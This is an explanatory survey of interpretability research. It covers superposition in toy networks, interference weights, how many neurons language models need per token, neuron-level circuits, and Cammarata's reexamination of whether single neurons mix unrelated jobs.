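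Elhage and colleagues found that a network with 400 features and 30 dimensions stored almost exactly two features per dimension, in opposite pairs, over a wide range of sparsity. Other arrangements included triangles, which fit three features into two dimensions, and, with sparser inputs, pentagons, which fit five. The researchers suspected this geometry was partly a quirk of the toy model, but were more confident that superposition itself would occur in real networks.

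*Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) trained the same kind of model on 10,000 equally important features, of which about 50 were active at a time. In a narrow network, the features split into two groups, one with directions of normal length and one with directions of almost zero length. The network always kept more features than it had dimensions, and the number it kept grew with the width until every feature had a direction. This happens at a width of roughly *E* ln(*n*/*E*), up to a constant of order 1, where *n* is the number of features and *E* is the average number active. For these settings, *E* ln(*n*/*E*) is 265. The formula has the same form as the storage limit for random directions.

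Guo and colleagues also found that sparsity affects the error differently on each side of this transition. Well below the critical width, the error comes mostly from dropped features, and it doubles when the number of active features doubles. Well above it, the error comes from interference, and the same doubling roughly quadruples it.

### Networks that compute with shared neurons

The compressed layer in these models has no ReLU, so it resembles the residual stream more than a layer of neurons. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained a second kind of network, with ReLU neurons in the middle, to output the absolute value of each input. Since |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), each feature takes two neurons if features don't share them, so a network with 40 neurons could handle 20 of its 100 features.

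Each neuron represented a single feature when inputs were dense. When inputs were sparse, neurons represented several features each, and the network handled more features than it had neurons. At intermediate sparsity, the neurons for the most important features tended to represent only one feature each, while others were highly polysemantic. Many neurons had a large weight for one main feature and small weights for others. A researcher who looked only at the inputs that most strongly activate such a neuron would think it represented a single feature.

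Some trained networks made the interference between features uneven. Suppose a neuron takes 2A − ½B as input, and its output is multiplied by ½ for A and by 2 for B. When B is −1 and A is absent, the neuron's activation is 0.5, which correctly adds 1 to B's output and wrongly adds only 0.25 to A's. When A is 1 and B is absent, the activation is 2, which correctly adds 1 to A's output but wrongly adds 4 to B's. Another neuron then lowers B's output whenever A is positive, and the final ReLU sets any negative result to zero. A, the more important feature, is left with little interference, but the network sometimes misses B.

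### Fifty neurons and a hundred functions

To test their method of splitting up weights, Braun and colleagues built a network closer in form to a transformer layer. It had 100 inputs between −1 and 1, most of them zero at any time. A fixed random matrix gave each input its own direction in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream. A single MLP layer with 50 ReLU neurons read from the stream and added its output back, and the answers were read off along the same fixed directions. The target for each input *x* was *x* + ReLU(*x*). The stream already carried *x*, so the neurons apparently only had to supply the 100 ReLU functions.

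The obvious solution gives one neuron to each of 50 functions and ignores the other 50. The mean square of ReLU(*x*) is 1/6 when *x* is drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, so ignoring half the functions gives an average error of 1/12, or 0.083, per active input. The trained network reached about 0.06 and treated all 100 functions similarly, so it seemed to be computing more functions than it had neurons. Braun and colleagues suspected that this solution depended less on sparsity than superposition should, and called it "compressed computation" to distinguish it from superposition.

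Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the residual stream. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions overlap by about 0.03, so each answer read from the stream contained about 3 percent of every other active input, with a random sign. The target contained no such mixture, and the neurons could therefore lower the loss by removing it. The set-up was equivalent to a plain MLP layer with the target

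ReLU(*x*) + *Mx*,

where the matrix *M* holds the corrections for the overlaps. The neurons had two jobs, and one of them was linear.

With the two jobs separated, Bhagat and colleagues could change the size of *M*. When they set it to zero, the network no longer beat the obvious solution. As they increased it, the advantage grew, peaked when the entries were around 0.03, and then shrank. To test whether the mixing had only helped training reach a good solution that would also work without it, they continued training a mixed network with the mixing removed. The loss immediately rose to the level of the obvious solution or higher.

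The extra job probably makes the task easier because *M* makes some directions in the space of inputs matter more than others. On average, ReLU passes on half of its input. *M* adds to this in about half of the 100 directions and partly cancels it in the others. The network can then use its 50 neurons mainly for the directions where there is more to do. Bhagat and colleagues found that the neurons' weights lay mostly in the 50 directions where *M* is most positive, but they could not explain the solution completely. Shi and colleagues point out that the loss curves come from single training runs without error bars, which is a reason to distrust the exact position of the peak. It is hardly a reason to doubt that the whole advantage disappeared, since two different experiments showed this.

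### Why the choice of loss matters

Removing the mixing did not show whether training could find a shared solution to the original task. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection and tried different losses. With squared error, the network again computed only 50 of the 100 functions. With the fourth power of the error, it computed all 100 about equally well, and its loss was about 1/28 that of the obvious solution.

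The fourth power penalizes a few large errors more than many moderate ones. Suppose one network makes an error of 1 on 50 functions and none on the other 50, while another makes an error of 0.71 on all 100. The squared errors add up to about 50 in both cases, but the fourth powers add up to 50 for the first network and about 25 for the second. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found sharing with every exponent above 2 that they tried, from 2.5 to 8.

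In the resulting network, each function uses five to seven neurons, and each neuron serves 10 to 12 functions. The set of neurons identifies the function. When the experimenters moved one function's activations onto another function's neurons, the largest output was always the second function's. They could rebuild all the weights from three numbers and a list of which neurons serve which function, with a loss only 13 percent higher. This is much better evidence of shared computation than beating a baseline, because it shows how the network computes the functions. The solution resembles the random codes in the construction by Hänni and colleagues, although it has only one layer and no error correction. Its outputs are systematically too small, which limits how much each active function leaks into the others.

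A July 2026 post by Linda and a collaborator explains why squared error is a poor choice for these experiments. With three features in two dimensions, exactly one active, and a linear readout, dropping one feature gives a squared error of 1 a third of the time, or 1/3 on average. If the features sit 120 degrees apart instead, the outputs are *r* for the active feature and −*r*/2 for the other two. The squared error is then (1 − *r*)² + *r*²/2, which has a minimum of 1/3 at *r* = 2/3. Both arrangements have the same minimum loss, so training on squared error doesn't favor either. The original toy model avoided this tie by passing its output through a ReLU, which sets the two negative values to zero and lets the 120-degree arrangement reach zero error.

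Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a network with few neurons to compute the AND of every pair of sparse inputs. Hänni and colleagues had solved this task by hand with each neuron reading only some of the inputs, but training produced dense circuits. A network can therefore have sparse inputs and share its neurons efficiently without having the sparse connections that would make it easy to decompose.

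### Telling real connections from false ones

Knowing all of a network's features is not enough to read its circuits, because features that share space also acquire unintended connections. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) demonstrate this in an informal note, *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, by treating the 2022 model as 100 tiny circuits compressed into 20 dimensions. Each circuit copies one feature from input to output, so the intended network has 100 connections, one from each feature to itself. But the matrix of virtual weights, *W*ᵀ*W*, has 10,000 entries, and the other 9,900 are there only because the feature directions overlap.

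In this simple case the real connections are easy to find. They are mostly larger, and they come out clearly positive in a second network trained from a different random start, whereas the false ones in the two networks are unrelated. Olah and colleagues then made the task harder. They took a larger sparse network, *y* = ReLU(*Ax* + *v*), with 128 features, and trained a compressed one to imitate it:

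*y*′ = ReLU(*W*_up *W*_down *x* + *b*),

where *W*_down squeezes the features into 16 dimensions and *W*_up expands them again. The matrix *A* consisted of eight separate blocks in which about one entry in ten was nonzero. That makes roughly 200 real connections among 16,384 virtual weights. Some false weights were now larger than some real ones, so no cutoff on size could separate them.

The note gives two main definitions of an interference weight. Under the first, interference is the difference between a virtual weight and the ideal weight it would have in a network with no need to compress. Under the second, a weight is interference if removing it lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged.

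The definitions can disagree. Suppose a real connection should have a weight of 1 but compression has shrunk it to 0.8. Under the ideal-weight definition, the weight contains −0.2 of interference. Under the loss definition, it is real because the network does worse without it. The definitions can also disagree when one false weight adds 0.2 to an output that should be zero and another subtracts 0.3. Removing the negative weight would leave the 0.2 uncancelled, so the loss definition may count that weight as real even though the intended circuit has no such connection. Weights that are real under the loss definition are useful to the compressed network, but some may only offset errors that compression caused.

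Defining real connections by their weights' effect on the loss has the advantage that it doesn't require knowing the ideal network. In the simple model, where the right answer is known, this effect separated the real connections from the false ones. The Transformer Circuits Thread later used the same definition for a small trained language model. But testing every weight takes a lot of computation. Ten million features would have 100 trillion virtual weights between them, and each would need its own measurement over a large amount of data.

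Olah and colleagues therefore tried substitutes that take less compute, such as a weight's size, its average effect on the feature it feeds, and how often it has any effect. These looked much more promising when judged by how much of the total benefit to the loss they kept than by how many real weights they found, because the connections they missed were mostly of little value. However, a weight counted as real in this test if its effect on the loss was above a small threshold, so the result shows only that the substitutes approximate the loss definition, not that the definition is right.

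False weights can be large when features never occur together. In another of their experiments, only one of two sets of 100 features could be active at a time. The weights between the sets varied more than those within them, and some were very large and negative. Such a weight does no harm, because its target should be inactive whenever its source is active, but someone reading the weights as a wiring diagram would see a strong connection. The weight could also matter on an unusual input that activated both sets. In the original toy model, Elhage and colleagues found that the damage from small, deliberately chosen changes to the input more than tripled as superposition formed. Olah and colleagues think that safety research can probably ignore interference weights for many purposes, but they are not fully convinced.

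Compression can also merge real connections. If two features share one dimension as opposites and the network must double both, a single weight of 2 is enough for both. Two separate circuits with a weight of 2 each would add up to 4, so the compressed weight is not the sum of the weights it replaces. Olah and colleagues take this as a warning for methods that split a network's weights into parts that must add up to the original weights.

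### Are real inputs like the artificial ones?

These experiments show that sparse inputs can make packing worthwhile, and that ordinary training can find packed solutions given a suitable nonlinearity or loss. Because the experimenters chose how many features there were and how often each occurred, the results cannot show that the inputs to language models are similarly sparse.

Elhage and colleagues argued that many features of text must be very sparse. A language model may store facts about people whose names appear less than once in a million tokens. But the formula from Guo and colleagues depends on how many features are active at once, which can be a large number even if each feature is rare. Suppose a model has a million features. If each is active on one token in 10,000, then 100 are active at a time on average, and the critical width is about 900 times the unknown constant. If each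 is active on one token in 100, then 10,000 are active, and the width is about 46,000 times the constant. A residual stream of 4,096 dimensions might have room for all the features in the first case but probably not in the second. Nobody knows how many features are active at once in a real model, and the same is true of circuits.

The features in most of these experiments are also independent, unlike those in real text. When Elhage and colleagues made some features occur together, the network gave them perpendicular directions if it had room and merged them if it did not. Features that never occurred together ended up sharing dimensions. Training can thus find directions that interfere less than random ones would, at least in small networks.

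The training task differs too. A toy network is scored on every feature it reproduces, while a language model is scored only on predicting the next token. Linda and a collaborator found their tie with squared error, which is not the loss language models use, so it is no reason to expect a language model to avoid superposition. In their experiments with one active feature, cross-entropy, the kind of loss that language models use, arguably produced the clearest superposition. But this loss applies directly only to the choice of the next token, and its effect on the middle layers is much harder to determine.

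Small networks do not always represent more features than they have neurons. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* estimates how many features a layer represents from the activations of a sparse autoencoder, and its estimates agree well with the known answers in toy models. For networks trained on algorithmic tasks, the estimate was about as many features as neurons.

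## How many neurons a language model needs on each token

Researchers can count the neurons that are active at once in a language model, but they cannot yet count the active features or circuits. Counting neurons is easy in a ReLU network, where the active neurons are the ones with nonzero activations.

### Counting zeros in ReLU networks

Li, You and colleagues (2022) counted the active neurons in T5, an early Google language model, and ViT, a transformer that classifies images, in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*. Before training, about half the neurons were active on any input, since a random weighted sum is positive half the time. Training did not reward sparsity, but afterward an average of 2.7 percent of neurons were active across the layers of T5-Base, with 12 percent active in the densest layer. Each layer has 3,072 neurons, so an average layer used about 80 of them per token.

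In T5's first layer, a few neurons were active about half the time, about 93.5 percent were active on less than a tenth of tokens, and none was permanently silent. T5's low average therefore didn't come from a few neurons always being on while the rest stayed off. Other models do have silent neurons. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2024) also looked only at whether each neuron was active, in the OPT models, which have between 125 million and 66 billion parameters. In some early layers of the largest model, more than 70 percent of the neurons never fired on a large and varied collection of text. Such dead neurons lower the percentage of active neurons without making the live ones more selective.

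Li and colleagues tested whether activations are sparse because of structure in the data, with each neuron responding to its own kind of input. They trained ViT on images with random labels, on images made of random pixels, and on an endless supply of new random examples. The activations became sparse in every case. With completely random labels, fewer than 10 percent of the neurons in each layer were active. Li and colleagues suspect that the training process itself causes the sparsity, and showed for a simplified network that the first steps of training push activations down. Sparse activations are therefore weak evidence that a network has divided its task into meaningful parts, because they also appear in networks with nothing meaningful to learn.

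Counting zeros stopped working when model builders moved to smoother activation functions. ViT normally uses GeLU, a smooth function much like SiLU, so Li and colleagues had to replace it with ReLU to count zeros. The change lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, but it required training the model with ReLU. To study an existing model with gated neurons, nearly all of which are nonzero on every token, researchers usually set the weakest activations to zero and measure how much the loss rises.

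### Switching off the weakest neurons

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters. In each MLP layer, a router chooses which blocks, or experts, process a token, and one further block, the shared expert, processes every token. The chosen experts in each layer have 4,096 neurons between them. On each token, Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 of these neurons with the strongest activations in each layer and set the other 3,776 to zero, which raised the loss by 2.9 percent.

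That rise is modest, but it is an average, so it could be spread evenly across tokens or concentrated in a few. If the original loss was 2 nats, for example, 97 percent of tokens might be unaffected while the loss on the other 3 percent doubled to 4 nats, which would cut the probability of the right token on those from 14 percent to 2 percent. Tigges and colleagues also describe restoring the model's reasoning with "double-negative" activations, which suggests that the damage was uneven. These are presumably activations in which both of a neuron's weighted sums are negative. SiLU never falls below about −0.28, so they tend to be weak, and a rule that keeps the strongest neurons will tend to drop them.

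The experiment also left the attention layers unchanged and kept all the neurons in the shared expert. inneratom-ai recalculated the share with the shared expert included and found that the rule keeps about 18 percent of the active neurons. That figure implies a shared expert of about 512 neurons, since (320 + 512) / (4,096 + 512) is 0.18. inneratom-ai then ranked all these neurons together, so that it could also remove weak ones in the shared expert. The model needed 12 percent of them to keep the rise in loss within 2.9 percent.

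| Neurons counted in each layer | Neurons kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen experts only | 320 of 4,096 | 7.8% |
| Chosen experts and the whole shared expert | about 830 of 4,600 | 18% |
| Chosen experts and shared expert, ranked together | about 550 of 4,600 | 12% |

The neuron counts in the last two rows assume the 512 neurons worked out above. The 12 percent figure is the fairest for the layer as a whole, because it treats both groups of neurons the same way. Counting the experts that the router did not choose would make the share look much smaller. If the router chose one expert in 32, the same 320 neurons would be only 0.24 percent of those in the layer's routed experts, but a person reading the computation would still have to look at all 320, plus the shared expert.

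Tigges and colleagues also found that neurons exert most of their influence when their activations are extreme, meaning above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. A neuron is in this range on about 6 percent of tokens, so on an average token about 6 percent of the 4,096 neurons, or roughly 250, should be in their influential range. This is not far from 320, so the two results fit together.

### Why the share falls while the number rises

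inneratom-ai tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Six were mixture-of-experts models and 17 were dense, meaning every token passes through every neuron. The study measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token with the rise in loss fixed at 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, while the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

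The share of neurons needed falls while the number rises because the larger model has so many more neurons. If 14,000 neurons are 37.9 percent of the total, the smallest model has about 37,000. By the same reasoning, the largest has about 1.33 million, or 36 times as many. The share fell by a factor of 1.76, so the number needed rose by a factor of 36 divided by 1.76, or about 20. For the number to stay at 14,000, the share would have had to fall to about 1 percent. Between these two models, each doubling of the total multiplies the share by about 0.9 and the number by about 1.8, on average.

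The other dense families show the same two trends, though the number rises at very different rates:

| Family | Smallest and largest model | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M and 27B | 100-fold | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B and 14B | 23-fold | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B and 7B | 7-fold | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
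| Granite | 2B and 8B | 4-fold | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The 2-billion-parameter Granite model needs more neurons than the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. Differences in shape or training between the families must matter a good deal, so a trend within one family is a poor guide to how many neurons a model from another will need.

Li and colleagues had already found this trend when they varied the width of T5's MLP layers and kept everything else fixed. Wider layers had more active neurons, but a lower percentage of their neurons were active. Models in a modern family also differ in depth, and a model with twice as many layers needs twice as many neurons even if each layer works exactly as before. inneratom-ai reports that the larger of two mixture-of-experts Granite models needed more neurons mostly because it had more layers.

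The loss budget is also slightly stricter for larger models. It is 2.9 percent of a model's loss, and larger models usually have a lower loss. The budget is 0.087 nats for a model with a loss of 3 nats and 0.058 nats for one with a loss of 2. Staying within a smaller budget takes more neurons. This can hardly account for a twentyfold rise, but it may matter for Granite, where the rise is only 1.4-fold.

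inneratom-ai titled the study as a reply to Cammarata's essay, which holds that about 90 percent of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. The counts don't test that claim, and inneratom-ai plans a separate labeling study that will. A larger model knows more, and if every neuron had exactly one job, a model that used more of its knowledge on each token would need more neurons. What the counts do show is that sparsity in percentage terms gives no assurance that larger models will be easier to read. At 286,000 neurons per token, nobody could inspect them all, however clean each one was.

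Compared with T5, these models look surprisingly dense. Leaving out 97 percent of T5's neurons does no damage, because their activations are zero, while the Gemma models need 20 to 40 percent of theirs even when some damage is allowed. Arora and colleagues suggest that the switch to gated layers may have let models hold more features without giving up sparsity. The comparison with T5 suggests instead that the switch reduced sparsity, but the comparison is loose because the models differ in size, data and training task, and nobody has trained versions that differ only in the type of neuron.

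### What the router contributes

*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Lee and Wermter, 2026) found that expert neurons in mixture-of-experts models were less polysemantic than neurons in dense models, and that the difference grew as the router used a smaller share of the experts. The paper compared the neurons by *k*-sparse probing, which trains a simple classifier to detect a concept from only *k* neurons. If very few neurons are enough, the concept is concentrated in them.

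inneratom-ai also found that expert neurons look unusually selective, in the sense that their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens. But they look this way only on the tokens that the router sends them. Suppose a router sends one expert nothing but punctuation. Every neuron in that expert will have its strongest activations on commas, periods and a few other marks, even if its weights are random, because it never receives anything else.

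To see how much of the selectivity came from this sorting, inneratom-ai replaced the router's groups with groups made by *k*-means, a standard method for grouping similar vectors. In the two models tested, the neurons looked almost as selective as before. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore comes from dividing tokens into similar groups, even when the method that divides them had no part in training the neurons. A dense model's neurons might also look more selective when measured on a narrow set of tokens.

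Because the router is part of the network, if it sends only punctuation to an expert, a neuron in that expert responds only to punctuation when the model runs, and a circuit diagram can rely on that. The diagram has to include the router, since describing the neuron alone would leave out part of the explanation. Such neurons are not evidence that neurons in general are selective.

inneratom-ai has not run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is. The finding may not apply there, and it doesn't affect the 2.9 percent result in any case, because that experiment measured how many neurons matter and not what they respond to.

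### A few hundred neurons for one behavior

Explaining a single behavior takes far fewer neurons. Arora and colleagues studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, using four sentence patterns in which the subject's number determines the verb form. For each pattern, they used 300 pairs of sentence openings, such as "The parents" and "The parent", to select neurons and 40 more to test them. They scored every neuron for its effect on the gap between the two verb forms, kept the highest-scoring ones, and set all the others to their average activations.

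A neuron's score is the difference between its activations on the two sentences, multiplied by the gradient, the rate at which the gap changes as the activation changes. If a neuron's activation is 2.0 on "The parents" and 0.5 on "The parent", and each unit of activation widens the gap by 0.1, its score is 1.5 × 0.1, or 0.15.

The gradient changes as the activation moves from one value to the other, because later layers are nonlinear. The standard remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradients over small steps between the two values. This is slow, and the average can be imprecise. Arora and colleagues got better results from RelP, which freezes the nonlinear parts of the network at the values they have on the current input. One backward pass through the simplified network then scores every neuron.

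With its nonlinear part frozen, a gated neuron outputs the product of two sums, *g* and *u*, and a constant. Raising both sums by 1 percent raises the output by about 2 percent, so a method that multiplies inputs by gradients assigns the neuron's inputs twice the neuron's actual contribution. RelP corrects this by halving the gradient at each multiplication of *g* by *u*.

With RelP, a circuit of about 200 neurons was enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Arora and colleagues count a neuron separately at each token. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons (32 layers of 14,336), so a five-token sentence has about 2.3 million candidates, and the circuit contains fewer than one in 10,000 of them.

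Earlier researchers had found neurons much worse than sparse autoencoder features for this purpose. According to Arora and colleagues, one reason is that they had treated the entries of the MLP layer's output vector as neurons. Each actual neuron adds to nearly all of those entries, so its contribution appears to be spread over thousands of units. Using the neurons' own activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Autoencoder features still had a slight advantage when scored with integrated gradients, but not with RelP.

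The autoencoders came from Llama Scope, a public collection, and had eight times as many features as the vectors they decomposed have dimensions. Arora and colleagues favored the autoencoders in one respect, by letting everything that an autoencoder failed to reproduce enter a circuit as a single node, although it is a vector and may contain many things. They got similar results with two Gemma 2 models. When they found circuits without paired sentences, or replaced mean ablation with zero ablation, neurons were still the sparsest choice.

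The connections within these circuits are less sparse. Arora and colleagues took the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and removed the weakest links between them. To keep faithfulness above 0.8, they had to retain on the order of 100,000 links, or about a hundred per neuron. Few neurons matter for subject-verb agreement, but tracing the computation step by step would still mean following many links between them.

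A second test used 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which require the model to work out the state first. Arora and colleagues kept every neuron whose score was at least 0.5 percent of the combined score of the five most likely next tokens. This left 257 neurons for the Dallas question. From these they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Dallas, one for Texas and one for saying "Austin". Strengthening or weakening the groups changed the model's top answer in five of six cases. For instance, when they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states.

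People found 23 of the neurons meaningful. The experiment shows that these neurons influence the answer, but not that they can produce it without the other 234. Arora and colleagues had also removed 12 neurons by hand because they were active on every dataset and at many positions. These neurons aren't specific to Texas, but the model may well need them. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

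They traced circuits for addition, for antonyms in several languages, and for what a model infers about its user. For each possible last digit of a sum, they found a neuron whose score reliably separated the addition problems with that last digit from the rest. These tasks all have a clear structure, and it is harder to say what circuit would choose the next word of an ordinary paragraph.

### Why the two counts differ so much

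The 8-billion-parameter Granite model needs about 170,000 neurons on each token, while the similarly sized Llama 3.1 8B needs about 200 across a whole sentence to choose between "is" and "are". The models differ, but the gap is mainly due to the two tests measuring different things.

The loss depends on the probability of every possible next token, averaged over varied text. After "The parents", a model has to detect that the text is in English and make a verb likely while leaving some probability for "of". It may also need information about whose parents they are. Suppose one neuron adds 3 to the scores of all verbs. Without it, the model might give a noun too much probability and predict the next token badly, but the gap between the scores of "are" and "is" would stay the same. The neuron would therefore be necessary under the loss test but not under the agreement test.

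Using paired sentences narrows the question further. A neuron that is equally active on "The parent" and "The parents" scores zero, however important it is to both. The circuit therefore explains only what differs between the sentences. This is a sensible way to isolate one computation, but it does not fully explain how the model continues either sentence.

The count also depends on the kind of ablation. Arora and colleagues mostly used mean ablation, which replaces a neuron's activation with its average, while Tigges and colleagues used zero ablation, which sets it to zero. Suppose each of 3,776 weak neurons pushes the residual stream in the same direction by an average of 0.001, with a standard deviation of 0.001 across tokens. Setting them all to zero shifts the stream by about 3.8. Setting them to their averages causes a typical error of only about 0.06, if their variations are independent.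 The average contribution is the same on every token, so one constant vector could replace it. Zero ablation may therefore count many neurons as necessary only because later layers depend on that constant. Mean ablation could give a much lower count on ordinary text, and one more useful for circuit analysis.

The count also depends on the order in which neurons are removed. Tigges and colleagues rank them by the strength of their activations, which is not the same as their effect. A neuron with an activation of 2 and an output vector of length 0.5 adds less to the stream than one with an activation of 1.5 and an output vector of length 1. Even a large addition has no effect if no later layer uses it. Keeping the same number of neurons in every layer may also keep more than necessary, since Li and colleagues found in T5 and ViT that the first and last few layers were denser than the middle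 ones. A better ranking could meet the same loss budget with fewer neurons, so these counts are upper limits on how many neurons the models need.

Arora and colleagues instead rank neurons by their effect, but this also has a drawback, since it requires knowing which output to look at. If a researcher scores neurons by their effect on the correct next token, the ranking can favor neurons that support the right answer and discard those that support wrong ones. The reduced model could then predict better than the original while being a poor explanation of it. Arora and colleagues reduce this risk by testing each circuit on sentences they did not use to find it. Ranking by strength has an advantage for ordinary text, where the correct output changes from token to token, because it doesn't use the correct next token.

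The many weak activations could still matter in combination. In a simplified example, the 320 strongest neurons in a layer have an activation of 1, the other 3,776 have an activation of 0.1, and every output vector has length 1 before it is scaled by the activation. If all the vectors point in unrelated directions, the squared lengths of the scaled vectors add up to 320 for the strong neurons and about 38 for the weak ones, so the weak neurons contribute about a tenth of the total. If the weak neurons' vectors all point in the same direction while the strong neurons' remain unrelated, the weak ones add up to a vector of length 378, compared with about 18 for the strong ones. The weak neurons could then determine the output even though none of them would individually pass a threshold for inclusion in a circuit. The modest rise in loss shows that this is not usual in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, but it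 could still happen on some tokens with little effect on the average.

Language models may use many neurons together to recall a fact. Shone and Dunlap found that many neurons usually have to be changed before a model gets a fact wrong, because the model recalls the fact along several paths. Yet Arora and colleagues adjusted a single neuron in Llama and made it answer most of their questions with the state instead of its capital. Both results can be true because changing one neuron can change a behavior even when the knowledge behind it is spread across many. The neuron they adjusted helps determine whether Llama names a capital at all, and Llama can answer "Texas" while still having "Austin" stored in many places.

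The 170,000 neurons that Granite needs could form about 850 separate circuits of 200 neurons each. Or most of them could each contribute a little and belong to no particular circuit. Circuit analysis would work well in the first case, since each piece of a prediction would have a short explanation. In the second, it would work only for clear contrasts, such as "is" versus "are". Researchers could distinguish the two cases by tracing circuits for many aspects of the same prediction and checking whether together they include most of the neurons needed in the loss test.

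## Whether single neurons mix unrelated jobs

A circuit of 200 neurons explains a behavior only if someone can say what each neuron does. For years, most researchers doubted that anyone could. A famous neuron in InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and car fronts, and much of that network looked just as hard to interpret. Cammarata, who studied it at the time, recalls that almost none of the neurons in its last layer were interpretable.

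Neurons in language models seemed no easier to interpret. In 2023, Anthropic's "Towards Monosemanticity" scored the interpretability of neurons in a small one-layer model out of 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The same year, an OpenAI project used a language model to explain neurons automatically. By the project's loosest measure, about 1.7 percent of neurons were interpretable.

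Scores this low could mean that neurons mix unrelated jobs, or that researchers had poor tools for describing neurons. Most of the field concluded that neurons mix jobs and turned to learned features. In October 2026 Cammarata, who had helped make the case for mixing, argued that that case had rested on weak tools and on flaws in one old network's design.

### Two famous examples, reexamined

Researchers used to study image neurons mainly by feature visualization, which adjusts a picture step by step until the neuron responds as strongly as possible. The picture can contain details that the neuron doesn't need in order to respond. For example, InceptionV1's training images include so many cats and dogs that whiskers and fur appear in the pictures, according to *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese press report on Nick Cammarata's essay.

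Cammarata's group kept the procedure closer to how real photographs activate the network, and also looked for what lowers the cat-and-car neuron's activation. The neuron then looked like a detector of V shapes. It responded to pointed fox faces, jets of flame and the spray from a fireboat, while round things such as balls and wheels suppressed it. The flames and the spray are neither cats nor cars but still fit the label "V shape". This makes it less likely that the label was invented just to connect cats and cars, which could be done for almost any two objects.

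The other example comes from *Zoom In*, a 2020 paper that Cammarata wrote with Chris Olah and others. A car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons in the next layer. *Zoom In* interpreted this as superposition, with the network storing "car" as a combination of dog neurons. That would require some later neuron to read the combination, but Cammarata now reports that none does. According to Cammarata's new analysis, the "dog" neurons detect objects that face the camera and look symmetrical, and later circuits for recognizing cars and for recognizing dogs both use that information.

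Cammarata adds that this was the only such circuit the paper showed, and knows of no other published example. The evidence for superposition in real image networks was therefore weaker than its influence suggested. But losing this example doesn't show that superposition is absent, and it doesn't affect the toy models in which superposition has been shown to form.

### A cleaner version of the same network

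Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, but with changes that later designers had introduced to help deep layers learn. By the essay's own judgment, the share of the last layer that was easy to interpret rose from almost nothing to between 99 and 100 percent. Versions covering a 300-fold range of sizes were also interpretable. The smaller ones had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had a neuron for each kind.

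高 describes a harsher test, in which the group cut one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The layer had no residual stream to carry information around it, so superposition should have appeared here if anywhere. Yet all ten neurons were interpretable. One responded to curves and rings in general, replacing ten detectors for curves at particular angles.

This seems to conflict with some of the theory. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) studies inputs that arise from a few distinct causes at a time, and proves that the best code gives each cause its own neuron if activations cannot be negative and there are enough neurons. With too few neurons, the best code spreads each cause over several of them. Small trained networks behaved similarly when they had too few neurons.

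The difference probably arises because visual features fit into broader categories. A curve at 30 degrees and a curve at 40 degrees can share a neuron for "curve", and the network loses only the exact angle. The features in a toy model are independent, so they have no broader category to merge into, and the training task penalizes the network for every one it fails to reproduce. Language models probably have both kinds of features. A model can use "car" for "sedan", but it has no broader concept that could replace the birthplaces of two obscure people. The image experiments are therefore better evidence about concepts than about stored facts.

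Older image networks are also harder to explain in terms of single neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* examined AlexNet and found that principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, explained the network more completely than neurons did and were easier to interpret. This result doesn't contradict the claim about modern networks, because AlexNet predates the architectural changes that Cammarata credits. But if InceptionV1 resembles AlexNet in this respect, the result counts against the essay's stronger claim that even the original InceptionV1 was never really tangled.

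### How "iy" became "do it yourself"

Many neurons in language models respond to things that look unrelated. Cammarata attributes most of these cases to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one job and takes on related ones, which can then lead to others. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", which contains them, and then "do it yourself", which means the same as "diy" but doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but "iy" and "do it yourself" look unrelated without "diy" to connect them.

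Under superposition, features share a neuron only because they rarely occur together, so almost any rare feature would do as a partner, and knowing one of a neuron's jobs would reveal little about the others. Recursive generalization instead predicts that the jobs are linked and that the neuron acquires them in an order that follows the links. Checkpoints saved during training can show that order, which makes them better evidence than an explanation based only on the finished neuron. Because people easily find links between even unrelated things, a strict test would mix real pairs of jobs with randomly matched pairs and check whether judges could tell them apart.

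Whether a neuron's jobs are related matters less for circuit analysis than for theories of learning. A researcher who finds the "iy" neuron in a circuit still has to work out which of its three jobs it is doing. If the jobs are related, the researcher has a better chance of guessing them all.

### What counts as one job

Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. The essay reports similar results for much larger models such as Kimi K3.

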